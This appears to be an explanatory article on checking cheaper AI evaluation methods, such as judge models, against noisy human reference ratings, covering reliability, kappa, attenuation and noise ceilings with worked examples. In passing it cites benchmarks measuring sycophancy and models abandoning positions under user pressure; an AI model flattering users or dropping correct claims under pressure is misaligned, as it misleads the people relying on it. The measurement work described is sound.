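# Noise in reference tests and the validation of new AI evaluation methods

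## How new AI evaluation methods are checked against a reference

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It might be a set of exam questions with an answer key, or a panel of experts who grade the system's written work. Good evaluations are slow and expensive, so researchers keep proposing cheaper ones, such as a language model that grades answers in place of people, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) cut to a tenth of its length, or a simulated respondent that fills in a survey. The standard way to check a candidate method like these is to measure how well it agrees with a reference, which is a test or rating that people already trust. References also contain errors, and the size and kind of those errors limit what the comparison can show.

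OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, is a typical case. For 220 of its tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work, without labels showing whether a person or a model had made them, and picked the better one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. To save time, OpenAI trained a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems, to make the same choices (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The judge's agreement with a human expert was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two human experts. OpenAI considered the judge only about five points short of a second expert, but did not call it a full substitute. The company marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the judge and still recommended human comparison.

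### The procedure and the four usual references

In nearly all validation studies, researchers pick a reference, run it and the candidate method on the same items or AI models, measure how closely the two sets of results match, and compare that figure with a threshold. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this for a medical benchmark in which physicians had written the criteria a good answer should meet. Three physicians who had not helped write the criteria read one model's answers to 159 cases and made 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. A judge model assessed the same answers against the same criteria and matched the physicians' majority vote on 94.5% of the decisions. For comparison, the researchers checked each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling the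 points on which those two disagreed. Agreement averaged 92.3%. The comparison is fair because the judge and the individual physicians were each measured against what amounts to a majority of three.

Zhao and colleagues still recommend the judge only as an approximation. They checked it on one model's answers and one part of the benchmark, then used it to grade ten models. A check on one set of answers may not hold for others. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a judge model passed a test for replacing a human grader on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by language models, which are what such a judge would mostly grade.

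Thresholds for accepting a new method vary a lot, but a common one is the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, the judge agreed with annotators on 86.7% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. The researchers concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people are with one another, which is a parity claim. Other researchers use a formal test. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) accepted a judge as a substitute for human annotators if it did about as well as at least half of them, with an allowance in the judge's favour. With three annotators and 50 items per task, the judges passed by matching two of the three annotators on one task and all three on another. Some researchers set the threshold in advance. In *Teaching Students to Question the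 Machine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the full set of student answers only after it had met preset criteria on about a tenth of them.

Human ratings are the usual reference, and researchers often treat them as correct. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) scored judge models by how far their grades were from expert grades on four benchmarks. They treated the expert grades as ground truth, though they warn that human graders make mistakes. On one benchmark, only one expert had graded each transcript, so there was no way to tell whether a second expert would have agreed.

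Evaluators use human performance as the reference when they want to know whether a system works as well as a person. GDPval also includes this comparison. Its experts judged 47.6% of the work from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original GDPval paper, to be at least as good as the human professional's.

Developers of a new or shortened benchmark usually compare it with an established one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so the established one may itself be invalid.

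The remaining option is to use an earlier model's scores or labels as the reference. Under the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, models have replaced people as both the judges and the fixed point for GDPval. A panel of judge models compares answers on the 220 tasks, and the scale is set by fixing an existing model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points.

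### Reliability, validity and two sorts of error

The standard measure of how noisy a reference is goes by the name of reliability. Treat each observed score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average that the measure would settle on if one could repeat it endlessly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the definition:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

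If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, the observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance. Suppose a benchmark's scores for a mixed group of models have a true variance of 16 and an error variance of 4. Reliability, the true variance divided by the observed variance, is 16/20, or 0.8. If the same benchmark, with the same error variance, is used on a few closely matched leading models whose true variance is only 1, reliability drops to 1/5, or 0.2. The test is no worse, but the models differ less. A reliability figure therefore describes a test as used on a particular group, and applying it to another group is risky.

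The term "true score" is misleading because its definition doesn't require the score to be correct. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can have a reliability close to 1, but it lacks validity, which is how well a measure captures what its makers intend to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a similar example in AI, a benchmark whose items correlate strongly because they all measure whether the models saw the test questions during training.

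A miscalibrated thermometer has a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction and remains however many readings are averaged. Noise varies from one repetition to the next, so it averages out. Doubling a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 to 100 similar items is alone enough to raise its reliability to 0.89. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link noise to reliability and systematic error to validity. They criticize early work on judge models for validating the models mostly by correlation with human ratings whose own validity is in doubt.

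Systematic error can be recognised in the data because it pushes disagreements in one direction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not), human annotators and a judge model labelled the same 299 responses. The judge flagged all 131 responses that the human majority had flagged, and 24 more. Noise would have produced some misses as well as extra flags. With ten times as many responses, there would be about 240 extra flags, and the rate of sycophancy would still be 52% by the judge's labels and 44% by the annotators'.

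Researchers sometimes confuse reliability with validity. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports that the marks of three human examiners correlated at 0.949, and treats this, together with similar results on other statistics, as strong evidence of a "reliable and valid reference standard". The agreement is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity, because three examiners who all misread a question in the same way could agree just as closely. A judge model that shared their misreading would then appear more accurate than it was.

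### What gets repeated

Noise is variation between repetitions, so its size depends on what one repeats.

| What changes between repetitions | Usual statistic |
|---|---|
| The same rater scores the same items at a later date | Test-retest agreement: percentage agreement or kappa between the two passes; correlation for numerical scores |
| A different rater scores the same items | Inter-rater agreement: Cohen's kappa for two raters, Krippendorff's alpha for more, intraclass correlation for numerical scores |
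| A different sample of items makes up the test | Split-half correlation or Cronbach's alpha, both of which come from how the items within one test vary together |
| The same model runs again on the same items | Correlation between runs, or the variance across them |
| The prompt wording or the scoring set-up changes | Parallel-forms reliability: correlation between versions that should be equivalent |

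Prompt wording can greatly affect a model's results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which GPT models seemed to hold human-like ethical preferences. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of those preferences. Elsewhere, trivial formatting changes have shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

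Agreement between human raters can also depend on which items they check. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of search methods for a chat-memory benchmark, two people checked a judge model's grades. They agreed with each other 92.7% of the time on a random sample of requests (kappa 0.79), but only 85.8% of the time on the full packet, which added other groups of requests (kappa 0.63). Reporting only one of these figures as "human agreement" would misrepresent agreement on the other set.

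A "reliability of 0.9" is uninformative unless the report states which sources of variation it covers. Dev and colleagues ran each judge once, at temperature zero (the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output), on the grounds that results then vary little. That is a sensible way to save runs, but it addresses only variation between repeated runs. A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still change it when someone swaps the order of the two answers in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues carefully estimated how much physicians disagree, but they have no estimate of run-to-run variation because, as they acknowledge, they put each case to each model only once. Even a test-retest correlation combines the effects of everything that changed between the two occasions. Different sources of variation also need different remedies. Adding items will not reduce disagreement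 between raters, and adding a second rater will not make a model's answers more consistent from run to run.

### Percentage agreement, correlation and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If an expert and a judge model grade the same 100 answers and match on 90, their agreement is 90%. The figure is easy to interpret, but it can be high even when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the expert passes 90 of the 100 answers, for example, a judge that passes every answer also reaches 90% agreement.

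Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert marks four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge marks them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the judge's marks rise by one for every two marks the expert's rise. Yet the two agree on only one essay, and the judge's marks are 1.5 too high on average. This doesn't affect the ranking of the essays, but it could let some pass that should fail. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports correlation and agreement separately. The rank correlation between judge and human scores was 0.54, and 40% of judge-human pairs were within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 46.7% of human-human pairs. The paper adds that these results do not establish exact agreement.

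Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for luck. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each verdict, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The judge that passes everything has an observed agreement of 0.90 and a chance agreement of 0.90, so its kappa is 0. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks with pass/fail criteria, the judge and human raters agreed on 96.2% of verdicts, and their pass rates were 69.1% and 69.9%. By chance, both would pass a criterion 0.691 × 0.699 of the time and both would fail it 0.309 × 0.301 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.576. Kappa is then (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.91. That is high, though the human raters, working from objective factual checks, agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. The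 judge's agreement with humans was 96.4% of that figure, but it disagreed with them about nineteen times as often as they disagreed with each other.

Patwardhan and colleagues set kappa aside for GDPval because their graders could also declare a tie, which turns the verdicts into an ordered scale. This is not much of an obstacle, since weighted kappa handles ordered scales, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. A rough correction for chance is possible even without it. OpenAI's measure gives full credit for the same verdict, half credit when only one side calls a tie, and none for opposite verdicts, so a grader that chose between the two pieces of work by coin toss would average 50%. The experts score 20.8 points above that level and the judge 15.7, about three quarters as much, so describing the judge as "only five points below" makes it look closer to the experts than it is.

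The percentage, the correlation and the kappa are all symmetric, so they stay the same if the expert and the judge are swapped. The researcher decided beforehand which of the two counts as the reference, and no agreement figure can justify that choice. The 24 extra flags in the sycophancy study could mean that the judge over-reported sycophancy or that the annotators missed some of it.

Agreement between people is only a limited guide to whether a judge is accurate. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, the judge and an expert reached a kappa of 0.52 on a four-way label for what happened to the model's original claim. Two experts reached 0.54 with each other. The researchers suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions the label requires, not from the judge. They may be right, but the judge matched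 the experts on only 44.9% of the responses where the two experts agreed, so a good part of the difficulty seems to come from the judge, unless both experts were wrong. Even a flawless evaluation method would sometimes disagree with a noisy reference, so every validation of this kind faces the question of which one is wrong when they disagree.

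## The highest agreement a noisy reference allows

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that predicts how much noise lowers the correlation between two measures. He was troubled that a correlation depended partly on how well researchers measured the two things, and he considered such a figure to be of little scientific value (Spearman, 1910). His formula also gives the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement to expect from a perfectly accurate candidate.

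### Why noise lowers a correlation

Suppose a human rater and a judge model mark the same essays. The rater is the reference and the judge is the candidate. Each mark is a true score plus an error:

judge's mark = T + e

rater's mark = U + f

The derivation assumes that the errors e and f are unrelated to the true scores and to each other.

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they move together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying out the two equations splits the covariance of the marks into four parts: T with U, T with f, e with U, and e with f. Under the assumption, the last three are zero, so noise leaves the covariance unchanged. It does increase the standard deviations. Reliability is true variance divided by observed variance, so the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Putting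 these together gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of candidate × reliability of reference)

If the essays' true scores have a variance of 16 and the rater's errors add a variance of 9, the rater's reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. A perfect judge, which reports the true score every time, has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so its observed correlation with the rater is √0.64, or 0.80. In Lin's example, a reliability of 0.40 limits the observed correlation to about 0.63, however strong the underlying relationship is.

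Most candidates also have some noise, which lowers the highest possible agreement further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how neural networks judge whether images look authentic, accounts for noise in both the human ratings and the networks. The researchers estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting 25 participants into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings. They estimated the networks' reliability from how well independently trained copies agreed, and took the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the ceiling.

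If the rater marks each essay only once, collecting more essays makes the estimate more precise but does not raise the value being estimated, which is still 0.80. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes this point directly after its own short derivation. A more reliable mark for each essay would raise the value.

The ceiling also depends on the essays, because reliability falls when their true scores are close together. The ceiling holds only if the rater's and the judge's errors are unrelated. If both over-reward long essays, the covariance of e and f is positive, and the observed correlation can rise above 0.80 without the judge being any better.

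### Telling good candidates apart

Noise in the reference also makes it harder to tell a very good candidate from a fairly good one. Suppose two judges have true correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with essay quality. Against a reference with a reliability of 0.64, these shrink to 0.76 and 0.68, and the gap between them narrows from 0.10 to 0.08.

Lower correlations also vary more from sample to sample. With a clean reference, the better judge's marks lie close to a straight line, so a small sample is enough to show the relationship. The standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²) ÷ √n, where n is the number of items. With the noisy reference, the better judge's 1 − r² rises from about 0.10 to 0.42, so its correlation is about four times as uncertain at the same sample size.

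Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation r that makes its standard error nearly constant, allows a proper comparison of the two judges. It is ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for n items. The gap between the judges on this scale is 0.576 with a perfect reference and 0.167 with the noisy one. If each judge marks a separate sample, the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 26 items per judge with the perfect reference and about 278 with the noisy one. Even with these sample sizes, a study would find a significant difference only about half the time, since the observed gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it.

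Researchers usually run both judges on the same items. The judges' results then tend to be correlated, so the comparison needs fewer items. But a validation study with 50 or 100 items and one rater per item still has little chance of distinguishing an excellent judge from a good one.

### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

Many validation studies use pass/fail verdicts instead of marks. Suppose half the answers in a set deserve a pass, and two raters each get 90% of the verdicts right, with independent errors that are equally common on good and bad answers. The raters agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of answers. Chance agreement is 50%, which makes Cohen's kappa 0.64. A perfect candidate agrees with a rater whenever that rater is right, which is 90% of the time, so its kappa with that rater is 0.80.

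A judge that agrees with one of these raters on 85% of the answers has therefore exceeded the 82% agreement between the raters without reaching the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, it is right about 94% of the time, so it makes fewer mistakes than either rater but can still improve. Anyone who took 82% as the maximum would miss both facts.

The same applies to one person's consistency over time. Suppose someone who is asked the same question repeatedly answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Any two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a candidate that always predicts A matches their answer 80% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because it compares two noisy answers, while the candidate's comparison includes only one.

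For correlations, the ceiling is exactly the square root of the correlation between two repetitions of the reference. If the reference has a reliability of 0.64, two repetitions correlate at 0.64, because both are equally noisy. A perfect candidate correlates with either repetition at 0.80. The kappas of 0.64 and 0.80 follow the same pattern.

For yes/no verdicts, though, the 90% ceiling assumes that the raters are equally likely to get any answer wrong. Suppose instead that they always agree on 64% of the answers and effectively toss a coin on the other 36%. They still agree on 82% overall (64 plus half of 36), but 82% is now also the highest agreement any candidate can expect, since nobody can predict a coin toss. An 82% agreement between raters is therefore compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 82% to 90%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across items.

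In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A similar rough calculation from that figure puts the highest agreement a judge could reach with an expert somewhere between 71% and 82%. OpenAI's judge agreed with experts only five percentage points less often than a second expert did, but it could be as much as 16 points short of a perfect judge.

People very often mistake the agreement between raters for the highest agreement a system can reach with the reference. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this mistake in research papers, university lectures and slides by well-known textbook authors. An earlier review they cite had found 20 systems, across six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between raters.

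To show why this happens, they simulated two annotators who each labelled half of 1,000 training items with some randomness. A simple statistical model learned from the combined labels and predicted labels for 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and chose it every time, while the annotators' labels still varied randomly. The 0.35 also fits the range described above, from 0.16 to √0.16, or 0.40.

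The simulation favoured the model by giving it all the information that the annotators used. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues hid one of the annotators' features from the model. It still beat the annotators' agreement in many conditions, but not when the hidden feature mattered enough. A real candidate that falls short of human agreement may well be missing something that people notice.

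The mistake can lead to unnecessary data collection. SimLex-999, a benchmark of word similarity, collected new human ratings partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older datasets. Those datasets may still have been good enough to tell better models from worse ones.

Real data from machine translation show a smaller gap between human agreement and the ceiling. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) resampled human ratings of 261 translation systems to simulate repeated evaluations. Across 1,324 pairs of systems, two human evaluations picked different winners in 6.5% of cases. A method that always picked the truly better system would have disagreed with a human evaluation in 4.7% of cases. The ceiling was therefore 95.3%, only 1.8 points above the 93.5% that a repeat human evaluation would reach. A small gap is expected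 if most of the human noise falls on pairs that are nearly tied.

Their results also show that noise in the reference can explain very little of a metric's disagreement with it. BERTScore, the best of the five automatic metrics they tested on translation, disagreed with the human verdict on 10.2% of pairs. Nearly all of that disagreement came from BERTScore's own systematic error, and noise in the human verdicts accounted for only 0.3 points. On close pairs, where human noise is greatest, the metrics' choices were often close to random too, so noise made a wrong choice look right about as often as it made a right choice look wrong.

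### The ceiling and the human standard

A school that wants to replace one of two human raters with a model needs to know how closely another human rater would agree with the same reference, since the model doesn't have to be perfect. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calculates this figure alongside the ceiling. When the reference is the average of two raters, a perfect model can reach an agreement of √(reliability of the average). A model as noisy as one human rater can reach √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the average).

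In a simulation with 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10, Uto added errors of different sizes to known true scores and measured agreement by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. With very small errors, the agreement between two raters, the estimate for a human-like model, and a perfect model's agreement with the average of the two raters were all about 0.99. With the largest errors, they were 0.48, 0.56 and 0.80 respectively. So as raters become noisier, their agreement with each other increasingly understates the agreement a model could reach.

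"Noise ceiling" can refer to either the human standard or the perfect-model figure. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both for the same ratings. The human standard compares each rater with the average of the others, which shows what a typical person achieves. The perfect-model figure is the square root of the reliability of the average rating, which shows what an ideal model could achieve. A claim that a judge "reached the noise ceiling" therefore means that it matched a typical person if the study used the human standard, but that it was nearly perfect if the study used the perfect-model figure.

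### How averaging raters raises the ceiling

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to average several raters. If their errors are independent, the average of k raters has the same true variance as one rater and only 1/k of the noise variance. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the resulting reliability. With r as the correlation between two individual raters, it is:

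reliability of the average of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two raters correlate at 0.50, one rater has a reliability of 0.50 and the average of three has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so using three raters instead of one raises it from 0.71 to 0.87.

| Raters averaged | Ceiling if two raters correlate at 0.25 | Ceiling if two raters correlate at 0.50 |
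|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.50 is realistic for subjective work. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), where people rated how well language models interpreted interview excerpts, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion. The researchers considered that modest but found the averaged ratings acceptable. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computational representations of meaning, single ratings had reliabilities of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.25 in three conditions, while averages of eight ratings reached 0.72 to 0.84. Averaging therefore raised the highest agreement the reference allows from between 0.50 and 0.63 to between 0.85 and 0.92.

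The formula applies to test items as well as raters. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that extending a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 to 200 similar items raises its reliability to 0.94. The highest agreement another measure can reach with the benchmark then rises from 0.89 to 0.97.

For pass/fail verdicts, a majority vote reduces noise as averaging does for numerical scores. Three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A perfect candidate would therefore agree with the majority on 97.2% of the answers, compared with 90% if the reference were a single rater.

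A better reference raises every candidate's agreement with it, even a mediocre one's, which can make comparisons unfair. A judge that is right 90% of the time, like each rater, agrees with the majority of three raters on 87.8% of the answers. If researchers compare that with the 82% agreement between two individual raters, the judge seems to beat people by almost six points, though it is no more accurate than they are. To avoid this, researchers need to measure a human against the same majority, excluding that person's own vote.

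Averaging does nothing, however, about systematic errors that all the raters make.

### Correcting an observed correlation for noise

Instead of improving the reference, researchers can run the attenuation formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would have been without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of candidate × reliability of reference)

For someone deciding whether to use a candidate, it makes more sense to correct only for noise in the reference. Noise in the human ratings is a defect of the validation study, but the candidate's own noise will still be there when people use it.

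*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe streets look with 3,669 human ratings. For the same model and images, the correlation was 0.125 against single ratings and 0.262 against each image's average rating. The estimated ceilings were 0.366 and 0.737. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.34 and 0.355, so the correction brings two very different figures to about the same value. Even with perfect human ratings, the model's correlation would be only about 0.35, so noise in the ratings is not the main reason it is low.

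The correction has had critics from the start, and Spearman complained of the opposition it met. One obvious problem is that it can produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. Suppose a perfect judge correlates with a rater at 0.80, as it should when the rater's reliability is 0.64, but a small repeat study estimates that reliability at 0.55. The corrected correlation is then 0.80 ÷ √0.55, or 1.08.

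In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker treats corrected correlations above 1 as a sign that the measurement errors are not random, and advises reporting them as 1.0. Errors shared by the judge and the rater would produce such values, but so can chance in a small sample. Reporting 1.0 makes the candidate look perfect when the calculation is faulty, so it seems better to publish the original figure and explain it.

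Estimates of reliability are often much less precise than in this example. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judge models with workers' ratings across occupations. The researchers randomly split the raters in half 200 times and correlated the halves' average ratings for 237 occupations. The median correlation was 0.049. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full set of raters then has a reliability of 0.093, which puts the ceiling at about 0.30. But the reported interval for the correlation between halves ran from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40.

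Suppose a judge had an observed correlation of 0.20 with those workers. The corrected value would be 0.66 using the central estimate, and 1.42 or 0.50 using the two ends of the interval. These figures ignore the uncertainty in the 0.20 itself, which the correction multiplies by more than three. With 237 occupations, an observed 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.32. Dividing by 0.305 stretches it to between 0.24 and 1.05, which is too wide to tell a poor judge from a perfect one. The researchers sensibly treat the ceiling as context that depends on its assumptions, and do not claim that it limits every correlation between judges and workers.

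A very low reliability may be due to chance, so it needs to be tested against zero. *SCRIBE* shuffled its ratings across items, which removes any real differences between the items, and recalculated the reliability 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled values was as high as about 0.13. The actual reliabilities, 0.72 and above, were well beyond what chance would produce, but a reliability of 0.10 in that study could not have been distinguished from zero.

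The answer also depends on whether the researchers repeated the marking with the same rater or a different one. Suppose a judge's marks correlate at 0.60 with one rater's. When that rater marks the same essays again a month later, the two sets of marks correlate at 0.90, but marks from two different raters correlate at only 0.50. Correcting with 0.90 gives 0.63, and correcting with 0.50 gives 0.85. Both results are valid, but 0.63 estimates how well the judge matches this rater's settled opinion, while 0.85 estimates how well it matches the average opinion of all such raters. A paper that reports only "0.85 after correction for noise" treats differences of opinion between raters as errors without saying so.

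The same choice arises for the candidate's reliability. For a judge model at temperature zero, a correction based on repeated runs would barely change the result, while one based on different prompt wordings could change it a lot. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the reliability of 0.093 combines disagreement between raters with differences in the tasks they happened to see for each occupation. The researchers warn that this figure cannot replace having several people rate the same response. When they grouped the ratings by broader occupational family instead, reliability was 0.731 and the corresponding ceiling was 0.85.

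Even a well-estimated correction is easy to misuse. Schumacker repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are unsuitable for significance tests. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives a clear example, in which eighty trained raters scored the fluency of second-language speakers. One rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, but the average of all eighty had a reliability of 0.98, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with that average. A single trained rater reached 0.62. The automated scorer's corrected correlation was 0.83, which the researchers stress is an upper bound on its performance, not a standard that human raters meet.

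## Human ratings as the reference

Three papers from 2026 report that a judge model agreed with people more closely than the people agreed with each other. This is partly because the people often disagreed, which makes the result weaker evidence for the judges than it seems.

### Judges that agreed with people better than people did

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three checks. The benchmark tests voice assistants in conversations between several people, and a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides whether each response meets a few pass/fail criteria. To check the judge, the researchers paid people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to label 216 responses on the same criteria. Eleven annotators supplied 869 usable labels. The judge agreed with 82.6% of these labels (kappa 0.63). Where two annotators labelled the same criterion,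 they agreed 79.3% of the time (kappa 0.56).

The comparison is fair because both figures measure verdicts against a single person's labels, not a consensus label. But the gap of 3.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors if each pair of labels is independent. The researchers call the judge "statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator", which is more accurate than saying the judge beat the annotators.

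Showing the annotators "the judge's textual evidence" may have raised the judge's figure. If the phrase means the transcript, the annotators and the judge both worked without the audio, and a transcript that left out something important would have misled both. If it includes the judge's own explanation, the annotators may have been inclined to agree with it.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tests whether models give up a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that no lasting self stands behind the model's commitments. GPT-4o judged whether each model's position had changed by comparing its answers before and after the attack. Two people labelled the same 30 items and agreed with a kappa of 0.395. On those items, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was between 0.405 and 0.469, apparently one value for each annotator.

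With 30 items, one more match raises kappa by about 0.07, so even the larger of these leads amounts to roughly one match. The judge had no lead when the label also distinguished partial from full surrender, with a kappa of 0.380 on 152 items compared with the annotators' 0.393 on their 30. Au and Noronha say only that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they suspect that most of the disagreement comes from borderline cases.

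The remaining study, *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o to grade taxonomies of privacy and security complaints that a program had generated from app reviews. GPT-4o graded the taxonomies on three questions, and two annotators each answered the same questions for 100 items. One question was whether a category was a more specific case of the one above it. The annotators agreed with each other on 66 items, while GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 74 and with the other on 72. GPT-4o's higher agreement could be due to chance in both cases.

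| Study and decision | Items with two human labels | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues: does the response meet the criterion? | 340 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Au and Noronha: did the model keep its position? | 30 | 0.395 | 0.405 to 0.469 |
| Fereidouni and colleagues: is the category more specific than its parent? | 100 | 0.351 | 0.459 and 0.461 |
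| Fereidouni and colleagues: are the subcategories equally specific? (weighted kappa) | 100 | 0.250 | 0.465, one annotator only |
| Fereidouni and colleagues: is the category new? | 100 | 0.189 | 0.174 and 0.228 |

This pattern is not universal. In GDPval, *EUDAIMONIA* and *MKA*, the judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

### Which annotator the judge agrees with

Fereidouni and colleagues also support their judge by reporting that GPT-4o gave the same answer as the annotators on 84.8% of the 66 items where the two annotators agreed about a category and its parent. This figure adds almost nothing, because it follows from the other percentages. On the 34 items where the annotators gave opposite answers, GPT-4o had to match exactly one of them. Subtracting those 34 matches from its total of 146 (74 with one annotator and 72 with the other) leaves 112. These come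 from items where it matched both annotators, so each item is counted twice. That makes 56 items, which is 84.8% of 66.

The same arithmetic can recover GPT-4o's agreement with Annotator 2 on whether subcategories are equally specific, which the paper doesn't report. With the four-point scale reduced to adequate or inadequate, GPT-4o matched Annotator 1 on 81% of items. The two annotators agreed on 53 items, and GPT-4o matched their shared answer on 79.2% of those, or 42. Its other 39 matches with Annotator 1 must come from the 47 items on which the annotators disagreed. That leaves eight for Annotator 2, so if the percentages cover all 100 items, GPT-4o matched Annotator 2 on 50 in total, the average expected from coin tosses.

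On this question, the GPT-4o judge resembles Annotator 1 but not Annotator 2. Annotator 2 may have been careless, or GPT-4o and Annotator 1 may have misread the question in the same way, and two annotators aren't enough to tell which.

Relying on a single annotator can even reverse a finding. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) had three trained annotators score customer-service conversations, but compared the AI judges only with the first annotator's scores. On one measure, which penalises an agent for asking customers for unnecessary confirmation, the three annotators' average scores for one group of retail conversations were 0.40, 0.87 and 0.46. The published ratio implies that GPT-4.1 gave about 0.70. GPT-4.1 therefore looks too generous compared with the first annotator and too strict compared with the second.

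Singh and colleagues' data also contain a gap between the human annotators and the AI judge that has little to do with human noise. On a safety measure for telecom conversations, the three annotators gave averages between 0.94 and 0.99, and the judge, GPT-4.1, gave about 0.17. The judge would have been far off whichever annotator had served as the reference.

### Why noisy raters are easy to beat

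A judge that makes fewer errors than an individual person will agree with people more often than they agree with each other, provided the errors are unrelated. In the app-review study, the agreement figures for categories and their parents fit two annotators who are right 80% and 77% of the time and a judge that is right 91% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated and equally likely whichever answer is correct. The three agreement figures are all needed to estimate the three accuracies, so they cannot also test those assumptions. If the judge and the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, a less accurate judge could produce the same figures.

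When human raters are less reliable, it is easier for an AI judge to agree with one of them more than they agree with each other. Suppose a judge has a true correlation of 0.70 with the quality of some essays. If two human raters correlate at 0.81 with each other, the judge's expected correlation with one of them is 0.70 × √0.81, or 0.63, which is well below 0.81. If the raters correlate at only 0.36, the same judge's expected correlation with one of them falls to 0.42, which is higher than 0.36.

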